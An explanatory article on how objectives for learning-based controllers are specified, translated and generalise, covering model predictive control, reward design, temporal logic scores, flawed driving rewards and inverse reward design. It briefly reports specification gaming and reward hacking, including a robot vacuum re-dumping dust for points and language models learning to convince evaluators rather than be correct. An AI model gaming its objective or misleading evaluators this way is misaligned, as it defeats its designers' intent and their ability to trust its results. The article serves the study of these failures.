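# Narrow and abstract objectives for learning-based controllers: specification, translation and generalisation

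## What is a controller's objective, and what makes it narrow or abstract?

A controller is a device or program that steers a system by measuring what the system does and adjusting its inputs. A thermostat does this for a room, and cruise control does it for a car. In a learning-based controller, engineers fit some part to data, usually the controller's model of the system or its rule for acting. Someone must also choose an objective, the function or principle used to score the controller's behaviour. Learning and planning are both meant to improve that score.

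Engineers often pick a narrow objective, one that scores a few specified quantities for one task, because it is easy to compute and check. People tend to describe what they want from a machine more generally, such as that it should be safe, or keep them comfortable without spending too much. An objective like this is abstract because it states an aim and leaves open which measurable quantities serve it. It is an open question which kind of objective generalises better, meaning that good behaviour in training carries over to situations absent from training. Turning an abstract aim into a function that a machine can optimise is also a practical problem.

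### The control loop

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out the general problem in a few lines of notation. The first describes how the system changes:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here k counts time steps. The state x describes the condition of the system at step k, and u is the control input, which machine learning researchers call the action. The disturbance w covers influences that the controller does not choose. The dynamics function f gives the next state from the present state, the action and the disturbance. A policy, u(k) = π(x(k), r(k)), maps the state, and possibly a reference value r such as a desired temperature, to an action. The designer looks for the policy that minimises an objective J, subject to constraints g(x, u) ≤ 0, which the controller must meet even if breaking them would lower J.

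In a small office building in winter, for example, the state is the indoor temperature, the action is the heater's power, and the disturbance includes sunshine and open doors. If the building loses 0.15 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, holding it at 21 °C when it is 1 °C outdoors takes 0.15 × 20 = 3 kW. The heater's maximum power is a constraint. The controller reads the temperature, sets the power, and reads the temperature again at the next step, which closes the loop.

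Schoellig and colleagues note that the dynamics, the objective and the constraints may each be partly or wholly unknown. But the methods in their overview mostly learn the dynamics, the policy, or the settings of an existing controller. For reinforcement learning without a model of the system, they list the reward function among the things the engineer must supply. Learning-based control therefore still mostly takes the objective as given. The exception in their overview is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

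### Two ways an objective enters the loop

Model predictive control and reinforcement learning are the two main routes from an objective to behaviour. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, treat both as ways of solving the same mathematical problem, a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a cost l for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ of at most 1. The value of a policy from a given starting state is its expected total cost:

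V = expected value of l(0) + γ·l(1) + γ²·l(2) + …

An optimal policy makes V as small as possible from every starting state. With γ = 0.99, a cost incurred a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same cost now. Many researchers maximise a reward where control engineers minimise a cost, and the two differ only in sign.

A model predictive controller optimises while it runs. At each step, it uses the latest measurement and an internal model to predict the results of different action sequences over a short horizon. It then picks the sequence with the best predicted objective value among those that satisfy the constraints, applies the first action, discards the rest, and repeats the calculation at the next step. In the office, it might plan for the next twelve hours, update that plan every hour, and start heating early before a cold morning. The objective is an explicit formula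 in the running program, so if an engineer changes 21 to 19 in it, the next plan changes too.

Reinforcement learning does most of this work beforehand. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network. It acts in a simulator or on the real system, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the observed cost. The finished policy usually maps states to actions without using the objective again. Changing the desired temperature from 21 to 19 then means retraining, unless the designers made it one of the policy's inputs from the start.

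According to Reiter and colleagues, engineers use model predictive control where data are scarce and a tractable model exists, and reinforcement learning where they can generate large amounts of training data. Model predictive control can guarantee that the system respects its constraints, but only relative to a particular model of the environment. For model-free reinforcement learning, the overview by Schoellig and colleagues lists the corresponding guarantee as "none intrinsic". Many current systems combine the two methods, and the survey by Reiter and colleagues is mainly about these combinations.

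The difference matters for generalisation. In a new situation, a model predictive controller computes its actions from the objective, so a bad result points to a flawed objective, a flawed model or a search that stopped too early. A trained policy relies on what it learned in training, which may not match the objective that the designers wrote.

### Two objectives for one building

Suppose the engineer instructs the office controller to hold 21 °C and writes this as a penalty. Each hour, the total penalty increases by the square of the difference between the indoor temperature and 21 °C, so a perfect score is zero.

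One day the staff leave for eight hours. The controller holds the building at 21 °C and scores a penalty of zero, but the heater runs at 3 kW throughout and uses 24 kWh to heat an empty building. A controller that kept the building at 16 °C would need only 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 kW, or 18 kWh over the same period, ignoring the cooling and rewarming at either end. Its penalty would be 25 points an hour, or 200 in total. The second controller uses less energy but scores much worse under the written objective. Nothing has malfunctioned, since the formula has no term for energy use or occupancy.

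"Keep occupants comfortable without waste" does cover the case. An empty building has nobody to keep comfortable, so a caretaker given only that sentence would turn the heating down. But sensors don't measure comfort or waste directly, and the sentence specifies neither a comfortable temperature nor a baseline for waste. The 24 kWh was wasted in the sense that nobody felt the heat, but even a better controller would have used some of it to rewarm the building before people returned. Translation is the set of steps that fill such gaps and turn a principle in words into a function a controller can optimise.

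### Scope, wording and form

The two heating objectives differ in more than one way, and words like "simple" and "general" tend to blur the differences. An objective's scope is the range of tasks it applies to. Its wording is concrete if the terms name measurable quantities and abstract if they do not. Its form is interpretable if a person can read the objective and predict how it will score a given behaviour.

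How broadly an objective applies doesn't determine how easily people can understand it. "Minimise energy" is very broad, since it applies unchanged to a heater, a walking robot or a chemical plant, yet anyone can read it and check it against a meter. A neural network trained to score how neatly a robot folds towels serves a single task, but nobody can tell from its parameters what score a crooked fold will get.

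| Objective | Scope | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold 21 °C" | narrow | concrete | readable |
| "Minimise energy" | broad | concrete | readable |
| "Keep occupants comfortable without waste" | fairly narrow | abstract | easy to read, harder to score |
| "Do not harm others" | broad | abstract | easy to read, harder to score |
| A neural network that scores towel folding | narrow | none | opaque |

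An abstract objective can be easy to understand but hard for a controller to apply. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives the example of "do not harm others". Following this rule in general means never acting in a way that directly harms another, whatever the situation. People find such rules almost trivial, but they are harder to handle computationally because what counts as following them varies so much with context. The paper separates this problem of application from the problem of justification, which is whether the rule is a good one in general, so a designer can be quite sure that waste is bad and still have no procedure for recognising it.

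Form is also a matter of degree, and a formula's total can be hard to interpret even when each term is readable. If an engineer adds a comfort penalty to an energy penalty, the sum does not show which of them drove a decision. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes this criticism of systems that maximise a single number. Such a system can report the state it perceived and that its action maximised the reward, but little else. With separate objectives, an auditor could also ask what trade-off the system made and what a different one would have produced. This is a reason to keep the terms separate, whether the objective is narrow or broad.

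A readable objective lets a person predict the scores of only those behaviours they have already thought of. For example, anyone who thought to ask about empty buildings could have worked out from "hold 21 °C" that an empty building would stay warm.

### Where the question comes from

The question began in machine ethics, before most of the systems it now concerns existed. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach summarised ideas that he and Colin Allen had developed in their book *Moral Machines*. He wrote that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a response, but a machine that will meet unanticipated circumstances needs an explicit way to evaluate courses of action. He described top-down approaches, in which designers build rules or an ethical theory into the machine, and bottom-up approaches, in which the machine learns from experience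 and from rewards for good conduct. He saw problems with both. Following even the utilitarian instruction to seek the greatest good for the greatest number would require vast knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and the learning algorithms of the time could not match the learning of very young children.

A few years later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, considered the same choice in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, asking whether designers should formulate ethics directly or have the machine learn it from human behaviour and writings. The institute judged direct formulation sufficient for self-driving cars but hard to pin down for a far more capable system acting freely in the world. If the machine learned its ethics instead, people might be unable to inspect what it had learned, and it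 might misread context or overfit its training examples. The survey also reported a complaint from researchers on long-term safety that seemingly any explicit moral code is incomplete and open to perverse interpretations, particularly outside the environment it was written for.

That complaint applies to "any explicitly encoded moral philosophy", which includes a single grand principle as much as a long list of prohibitions, although it is sometimes taken to favour general principles over specific rules. Wallach's top-down category likewise includes both the Ten Commandments and the utilitarian maxim. The early debate mainly compared written objectives with learned ones, rather than narrow objectives with abstract ones, and it relied on argument and thought experiments, with very little data.

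Experiments have since become possible, mainly with language models, but they have not settled the question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of systems that carry out tasks on their own, says that Constitutional AI, a training method built on written principles, reduces dependence on narrow reward signals. It adds that the experiments it cites do not establish that the method works for long tasks.

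### Three links at which generalisation can fail

For an objective to produce good behaviour in a new situation, it must capture the designer's intention, the trained policy must follow it, and the policy must still do so when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Analytics India Magazine reports that the AI company DeepMind makes a similar distinction between the designer's wishes, the blueprint engineers build from, and the resulting behaviour.

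"Hold 21 °C" is a proxy objective, a written stand-in for what the engineer wanted, and it fails because it leaves out the people. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) observes that the difficulty starts before anyone writes a formula, since human goals are often amorphous and people may struggle to say what they want, even to themselves. They then have to convey the goal to the machine. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system exploits the literal wording of its objective against the designer's intent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) points out that most known cases were found after the fact, when someone noticed that a system had found an unintended shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from language models, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing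 human evaluators that they were correct, without making them better at being correct.

Suppose the engineer repairs the heating objective so that it penalises cold rooms only when people are present, and penalises energy use throughout. Training can still go wrong. If the staff in the training data always arrive at eight and leave at six, a policy that follows the clock scores exactly as well as one that follows the occupancy sensor. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that this can happen even when designers specify the goal perfectly, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes it to an underspecified system. The disagreement looks largely verbal, because the DeepMind paper counts the training data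 as part of the specification, so data with no irregular days leaves the system underspecified. Better wording alone would not help here, because a policy trained on "keep occupants comfortable without waste", however well that objective was translated, could follow the clock just as easily.

Whether the clock rule does harm depends on the conditions of use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises this. A situation is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true goal lead to results that differ by at least a set amount. α is the share of distinguishing situations in training and β is their share in use, with α smaller than β. The paper focuses mainly on α close to zero, where training offers almost no evidence against the wrong goal, and β close to one, where pursuing the wrong goal makes a difference nearly all the time. If the office stood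 empty on 5 of the 250 working days in the training data, α is 0.02. If the firm later has everyone work from home two days a week, β is 0.4, and the clock-following policy heats an empty building on those days.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a parable from image recognition that illustrates the same point in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it seemed to work remarkably well. Researchers then noticed that every Soviet tank in the pictures stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. Taylor and colleagues would like such a system to detect that it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and request clarification. They distinguish two broad lines of work: making the intended goal easier to specify, and designing systems that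 do little damage when the specification is somewhat wrong.

Conditions can also change while the objective stays the same. If the owner insulates the office and heat loss falls from 0.15 to 0.08 kW per degree, holding 21 °C on the same cold day takes 1.6 kW instead of 3. A model predictive controller that still uses the old heat-loss figure will plan for too much heat. Each new temperature reading corrects part of the error, and refitting the model can correct much of the rest. A policy trained without a model has no separate heat-loss figure to correct, so the engineers must retrain it unless its training already included well-insulated buildings.

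## How are narrow, readable objectives written?

The office controller's squared temperature penalty is a simple case of the quadratic cost, a standard objective in control engineering. Engineers also write objectives as weighted sums and temporal logic formulas, and researchers have more recently tried sets of tests, program code and decision trees. All of these forms are interpretable, but planning and training favour the highest-scoring behaviour, and identifying that behaviour is harder than scoring a given one.

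### Quadratic costs

For a state x, a reference value r and an action u, the quadratic cost of one time step is

(x − r)ᵀQ(x − r) + uᵀRu

and the controller minimises the sum of these costs over time. Q and R are matrices of weights that the engineer chooses. The office has one temperature T and one heater, so each matrix shrinks to a single number and the cost becomes Q(T − 21)² + Ru², where u is the heater's power in kilowatts. The first term penalises discomfort and the second penalises effort.

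Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so one hour at 2 °C from the target counts as much as four hours at 1 °C. The formula also treats an office that is too warm like one that is too cold by the same amount.

The weights are harder to read. A higher R penalises heating more, but the engineer has to calculate how much colder the office will be. When it is 1 °C outdoors, holding the office at temperature T takes 0.15 × (T − 1) kW. If Q and R are both 1, the steady temperature with the lowest cost is about 20.6 °C. If the engineer raises R to 10 to save energy, that temperature falls to about 17.3 °C.

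Quadratic costs are popular partly because they make the optimisation easy. When the dynamics are linear and no constraint is active, the best policy is also linear, u = −Kx, where x is now the deviation from the target. A computer can calculate the gains K directly from the dynamics, Q and R. Engineers call this controller the linear-quadratic regulator.

### Weighted sums of features

Driving involves many quantities that have no natural target value, such as progress, damage and time spent in the wrong lane. Designers usually measure each one as a feature, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed rewards of this kind from published research. One comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator:

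reward = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the distance in metres that the car has advanced along its route since the previous step, and Δv is its change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the proportion of the car that overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane, respectively.

The signs all look right, since progress increases the reward and damage reduces it. The weights set how much each feature counts relative to the others. Speeding up by 20 km/h adds as much reward as one metre of progress, and moving fully onto the pavement subtracts as much as two metres of progress would add.

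### Requirements over time

In a sum, good moments can make up for bad ones. A car that nearly touches the vehicle ahead once can still have an excellent average gap. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that should hold over a period of time, such as "always keep a 2 m gap". *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines each formula twice, once as a yes-or-no condition and once as a score. The main rules are:

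| Formula | When it holds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| v ≥ c | the signal v is at least c | v − c |
| v ≤ c | the signal v is at most c | c − v |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | A holds at every moment in the time window | the smallest score in the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some moment in the time window | the largest score in the window |

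Suppose a car measures gaps of 5, 3 and 2.4 m. For "gap ≥ 2 m", the scores at the three moments are 3, 1 and 0.4. "Always" takes the smallest score, so the requirement scores 0.4. If the last gap had been 1.9 m, the requirement would have scored −0.1.

The score is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it did not. A score of zero is ambiguous (*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification*, 2017). In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), one robot movement scores 0.1, while another scores −0.05 because it enters a region the robot must always avoid.

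The size of the score also indicates how far a signal can be perturbed before the verdict changes. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines this distance as robustness, and the calculated score never overstates it. In the driving example, the car would still meet the requirement if every gap were 0.3 m smaller than measured.

Requirements can be combined. If the car must also close the gap to 3.5 m or less at some point, the scores for that condition are −1.5, 0.5 and 1.1, and "eventually" takes the largest, 1.1. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of 0.4 and 1.1, so the combined score is still 0.4.

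Taking the minimum prevents several safe moments from making up for a dangerous one, but it also discards information. Gaps of 2.4, 2.4 and 2.4 m also score 0.4, and a learning algorithm can't raise the score by improving any moment except the worst. Researchers have therefore proposed smoother scores, including the one in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020). Another difficulty is that when one requirement is in metres and another in km/h, the smaller number may be smaller only because of its unit. The designer then has to rescale them, which reintroduces weights.

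### Tests in place of a reward

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (AAAI-26), Yu, Wu and Ke have the designer write tests instead of setting weights by hand. Each test applies to a whole trajectory, the record of states and actions from one attempt. A pass-fail test returns 1 or 0, and an indicative test returns a number that measures performance. The goal is a policy whose trajectories pass every pass-fail test.

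A learning algorithm also needs a way to tell which of two failed trajectories came closer to passing. The method ranks the trajectory that passes more tests higher. Two trajectories that pass every test count as equal. For any other tie, the method compares them on the tests that past trajectories have failed most often, and then on the indicative measures, starting with the one that training has improved least. Because the criteria are applied in order, nobody has to set weights between them, such as how much height is worth a given gain in speed.

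The method then trains a neural network to give higher scores to the preferred trajectories, and a second network to divide each score among the individual steps. The policy learns from these per-step scores, so the reward that training maximises is not readable, even though the designer's tests still are.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with the handcrafted rewards of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Their tests used the same quantities as those rewards, so the comparison mainly showed the effect of the objective's form. With the same underlying learning algorithm, the tests matched or beat the handcrafted rewards, although learning was slower at first. With a different algorithm, the tests did much worse on some tasks.

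The most informative task required a two-legged walker to run while keeping its torso upright and its height above 1.2. The handcrafted reward was

((3 × stand + upright) / 4) × ((5 × move + 1) / 6)

where the three components measure height, posture and speed. Height has three times the weight of posture, yet the policy trained on this reward kept the torso upright and failed to stand high enough. The multiplication suggests one way this can happen. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and posture is perfect. A walker at full height with a speed score of 0.5 gets 0.58, while one that crouches to a height score of 0.8 and raises its speed score to 0.7 gets 0.64. The test-trained policy matched the other policy's speed and met both the posture and height requirements, but all three measures fluctuated more. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a test for variation in height, which shows how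 easily a designer can extend such an objective, and also that someone has to notice the omission first.

### Code and trees

A reward can also be a short program. In *OCALM* (2024), Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues had a language model write rewards for four Atari games. The model received a description of each game and a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and sizes. It first wrote functions for relations between objects, such as whether two collide, and then combined these into a reward in Python. Finally, it rescaled the reward to lie between −1 and 1.

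The researchers trained agents on these programs and measured them by the game's own score, which the agents never saw. They compared them with agents trained directly on that score, and with agents whose reward program the language model had written in one go, without the relations or the rescaling:

| Game | Trained on game score | Full method | Without relations | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
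| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

The full method came close to the game's own score in Freeway and Pong. It got about 60% of the comparison score in Seaquest, and in Skiing every trained agent did worse than random play. The paper's text describes the two versions as equivalent in Pong, which is inconsistent with these numbers. Each setting had only three training runs. The simpler version also left out the rescaling, so the relations may not explain the whole difference.

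Decision trees are another readable form. A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, with a fixed reward at the end of each branch. For a car, the first question might be whether the gap is below 2 m. If it is, the reward is −10. If not, the next question might be whether the speed is within 5 km/h of the limit, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue built such trees from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. Anyone can trace a score to a single path through the tree, but larger trees are harder to read, since a full tree with ten questions along each branch has 1,024 endings.

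### Debugging, auditing and proof

The best practical argument for readable objectives is that people can find their faults. When the simpler reward program for Freeway produced a score of zero, Kaufmann and colleagues traced the failure to code that did not identify the chicken the player controls. If a neural network had given the same useless reward, they could not have traced the failure to a specific line.

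The code also contains oddities that did no obvious harm. The full reward for Pong gives the agent a small bonus when the ball hits either paddle, including the opponent's. The full reward for Freeway gives up to 0.1 for every step the chicken spends near the top of the screen, so waiting there for about ten steps gives as much reward as finishing the crossing. The trained agents evidently did not just wait there, since they scored nearly as well as those trained on the real score. An auditor could have found this loophole by reading the formula, but could not have predicted from the formula alone whether trained agents would exploit it.

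Reading an objective cannot reveal goal misgeneralisation, however. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents trained on Pong could learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and then failed when the opponent was hidden. The researchers found and fixed the problem by making the policy readable too, using named relations between objects that a person could remove. The same relations can serve as features in a weighted-sum reward, for example to penalise distance from the ball.

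Simple objectives can also support proofs, and the linear-quadratic regulator is the classic case. Take a system with one state that drifts away from its target, dx/dt = ax + bu, with a and b positive. For a cost that adds up Qx² + Ru² over time, with positive weights, the optimal gain K satisfies

bK = a + √(a² + b²Q/R)

Suppose that the real actuator has m times the effect that the engineer's model assumes. The system then follows dx/dt = (a − mbK)x, which returns to the target whenever mbK is greater than a. Since bK is always more than 2a, this holds for any m of at least one half. Whatever weights the engineer chooses, they know before building anything that the controller will tolerate an actuator half as strong as expected, or many times stronger.

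Larger systems have the same kind of guarantee. With continuous control and exact measurement of every state, a regulator with one actuator stays stable for any m above one half. It also tolerates up to 60 degrees of phase shift, a form of delay in the loop.

The guarantee also depends on what the controller can measure. Real controllers often measure only some of the states and estimate the others from noisy readings. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* addresses this case, and its full abstract reads: "There are none." His counterexample has two states, and the controller measures only the first. With the state weight and the disturbance intensity both set to 60, a regulator that measured both states would keep the system stable with any actuator that had more than 20% of its modelled strength. When the controller has to estimate the second state, the system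 becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1% too strong or more than 8% too weak.

Both versions use the same readable cost function. Doyle's result allows that a controller with an estimator can still be robust, but engineers have to check each design separately because a simple objective no longer guarantees the margin.

### Clear terms, unclear totals

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one in which it stays parked. People would presumably rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crashing trip a higher total. One of the seven was for a racing game, where ordinary safety standards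 do not apply.

Under the CARLA reward, one of the seven, a car that crashes on a 1 km route earns 500 for the distance it drove before the crash and 3 for reaching 60 km/h. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. It therefore scores about 501, while a car that stays parked scores 0. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times greater for staying parked to score higher.

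The pavement term has a less visible problem. It counts changes in overlap, so a car loses 2 when it drives fully onto the pavement and gets 2 back when it leaves. If future rewards are not discounted, the term's total is the same whether the car drives on the pavement for one metre or a hundred.

The two rewards that passed the first test still accept a great deal of risk. One of them, for crossing an intersection, has only three terms: −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. By the review's estimates, a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. Driving and waiting are then equally good if the probability p of success satisfies

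−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. The other reward breaks even at roughly one crash per kilometre. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would approve a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, though Knox and colleagues expect the qualitative results to hold under other reasonable assumptions. The ten rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so they are not evidence about current driving systems. A person could understand nearly every term in them, yet their designers published totals that rewarded crashing, which is good evidence that readable terms do not guarantee a sound objective.

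One defence of low collision penalties is that an untrained controller crashes often, so a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They recommend starting from a better policy, or gradually raising the penalty to a realistic value during training, instead of leaving the final objective too lenient.

The review also supports the case for auditing. Knox and colleagues found these faults with arithmetic, without training any cars. But they often needed help from the original researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a trip. A published formula is hard to audit if the reader does not know how often the controller receives the reward or when a trip ends.

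Training can produce the wrong behaviour even when the total reward ranks the behaviours correctly. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) wanted a controller to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. Their reward at each step was 1 − |θ|/π − 0.1|u|, where θ is the angle from upright and u is the torque, plus a bonus of 1 when the angle was below 0.5 radians. They found this formula by trial and error, and it gave the best results, but many of the controllers kept the pendulum spinning. Balancing gives a reward of 2 per step, hanging still gives 0, and spinning at a steady speed averages about 0.6 because the pendulum keeps passing through rewarded angles. Spinning is far from optimal, but a search that starts with a hanging pendulum may find it before it finds balancing.

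Individual terms can also be less clear than they look. Knox and colleagues point out that the fraction of the route completed, an obvious measure of progress, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would much prefer the second, because they can make other plans when a trip is cancelled.

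One proposal for avoiding arbitrary weights is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A shared unit would make the trade-offs between outcomes explicit and let people debate them, although passenger comfort and respect for the law would still be hard to price.

The usual practice was much less systematic. For eight of the ten papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or features until the trained policy behaved well enough. This can hide a bad exchange rate, because the designers stop adjusting once the behaviour looks right in their simulator. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward may be overfitted to the setting in which the designers tuned it, and that its effects in untested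 settings are unknown.

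## Why do narrow objectives fail in situations their designers did not foresee?

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns one point for every gram of dust it picks up. On a floor with 100 grams of dust, it scores 100 by cleaning once. If it can also empty its dust box, it can tip the dust out and pick it up again, scoring 1,000 by picking up the same dust ten times. The example goes back to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites it as a case of reward hacking, also called specification gaming.

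The designer presumably pictured a machine that could only remove dust, so a higher score would always mean a cleaner floor. DeepMind (2020) attributes this kind of behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and a better algorithm would only find the behaviour sooner.

### What the objective leaves out

The vacuum cleaner's reward includes the dust it takes in but not the dust it lets out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about such omissions. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. The machine's objective includes only J of them, where J < L, and increases with each one it includes. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources and has a lowest possible value.

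If the machine settles on a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective mentions. That would raise the objective, so the machine would not yet have reached its best state.

That may be tolerable, depending on how low the minimum is. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it is not. Loosely, the conditions are that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or very bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The person's utility then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes they left out and however the machine searches. Leaving out one attribute is enough, so a longer list gives no protection unless it is complete.

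Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, so utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. As the system raises the first two together and lets the other two fall, utility rises until all four equal 5, for a total of 20. The system then continues, because the objective can still improve, until the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

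The paper describes two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but someone has to know what to hold constant. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective. This works if the machine acts slowly enough for the person to react and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a listed one. The person should then list whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, these are revenue and quality at first, because they are scarce, but no longer once all four attributes reach 5. Without the second condition, the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

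The theorem only partly applies to "Hold 21 °C", because that objective's penalty cannot go below zero. Once the office is at 21 °C, using more energy cannot reduce the penalty further, so the controller wastes at most 24 kWh on the empty building. A controller told to make the office as warm as possible would run the heater at full power all winter. Both objectives omit energy use, but a target value limits the resulting damage.

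### Treating the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an objective that works well until the robot meets terrain its designer did not foresee. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. Her maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and her reward produces good routes on all of them. The robot then encounters lava. If it takes the reward literally, it treats lava as having a penalty of zero, because Alice specified none, and drives straight through it.

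In inverse reward design, the robot instead treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, and takes into account the maps she had in mind when she wrote it. Any two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour on those maps explain her choice equally well. A lava weight of 0 and a lava weight of −10 are such a pair, because no route on her maps crossed any lava. The robot calculates the probability of each candidate as

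P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights, w̃ is the weights Alice wrote, and M̃ is the training map. φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot meets on average when it follows Alice's reward on that map, so w·φ̃ is this behaviour's score under w. β is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be, and P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot has seen her reward. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Dividing by it prevents a candidate from seeming likely just because every behaviour scores highly under it.

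The lava entry in φ̃ is zero, so the lava weight has no effect on w·φ̃. It also has no effect on Z̃, because the map had no lava for the robot to cross under any reward. Alice's reward therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of lava weights of 0 and −10.

The robot still has to choose a route under this uncertainty. Suppose that each step subtracts 1 from the score. The direct route takes 5 steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes 12. The direct route scores −5 if the lava weight is 0 and −15 if it is −10, while the detour scores −12 in both cases. If the two weights are equally likely, the direct route averages −10, so a planner that maximises the average score drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a planner that guards against the worse case, which takes the detour because −12 is better than −15.

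They tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for lava that had never been active in training. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In the most realistic versions, the robot had no lava indicator and instead received 50 numbers describing each cell.

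The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that optimised the reward as written. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The classifier has to put lava into one of these three categories, and across a whole map it is fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises. A lava weight of +10 would fit Alice's reward just as well, and the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Caution also needs a safe default, which the detour provides here. The empty office has no safe default, since keeping it warm may waste energy and letting it cool may annoy someone who comes back early. Guarding against the worse outcome doesn't help until someone decides how bad each one would be.

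The other limits are more technical. The robot has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in complicated environments. The candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward, and the method considers only weighted sums of features. The experiments also used simulated designers, and real designers may make more systematic mistakes.

### Separate rewards and further questions

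Part of Alice's difficulty is that one reward has to work everywhere. Changing a weight to fix the behaviour on one map can spoil it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each reward as independent evidence about one true reward, so it multiplies their probabilities:

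P(θ | all rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M̃₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, M̃ₙ)

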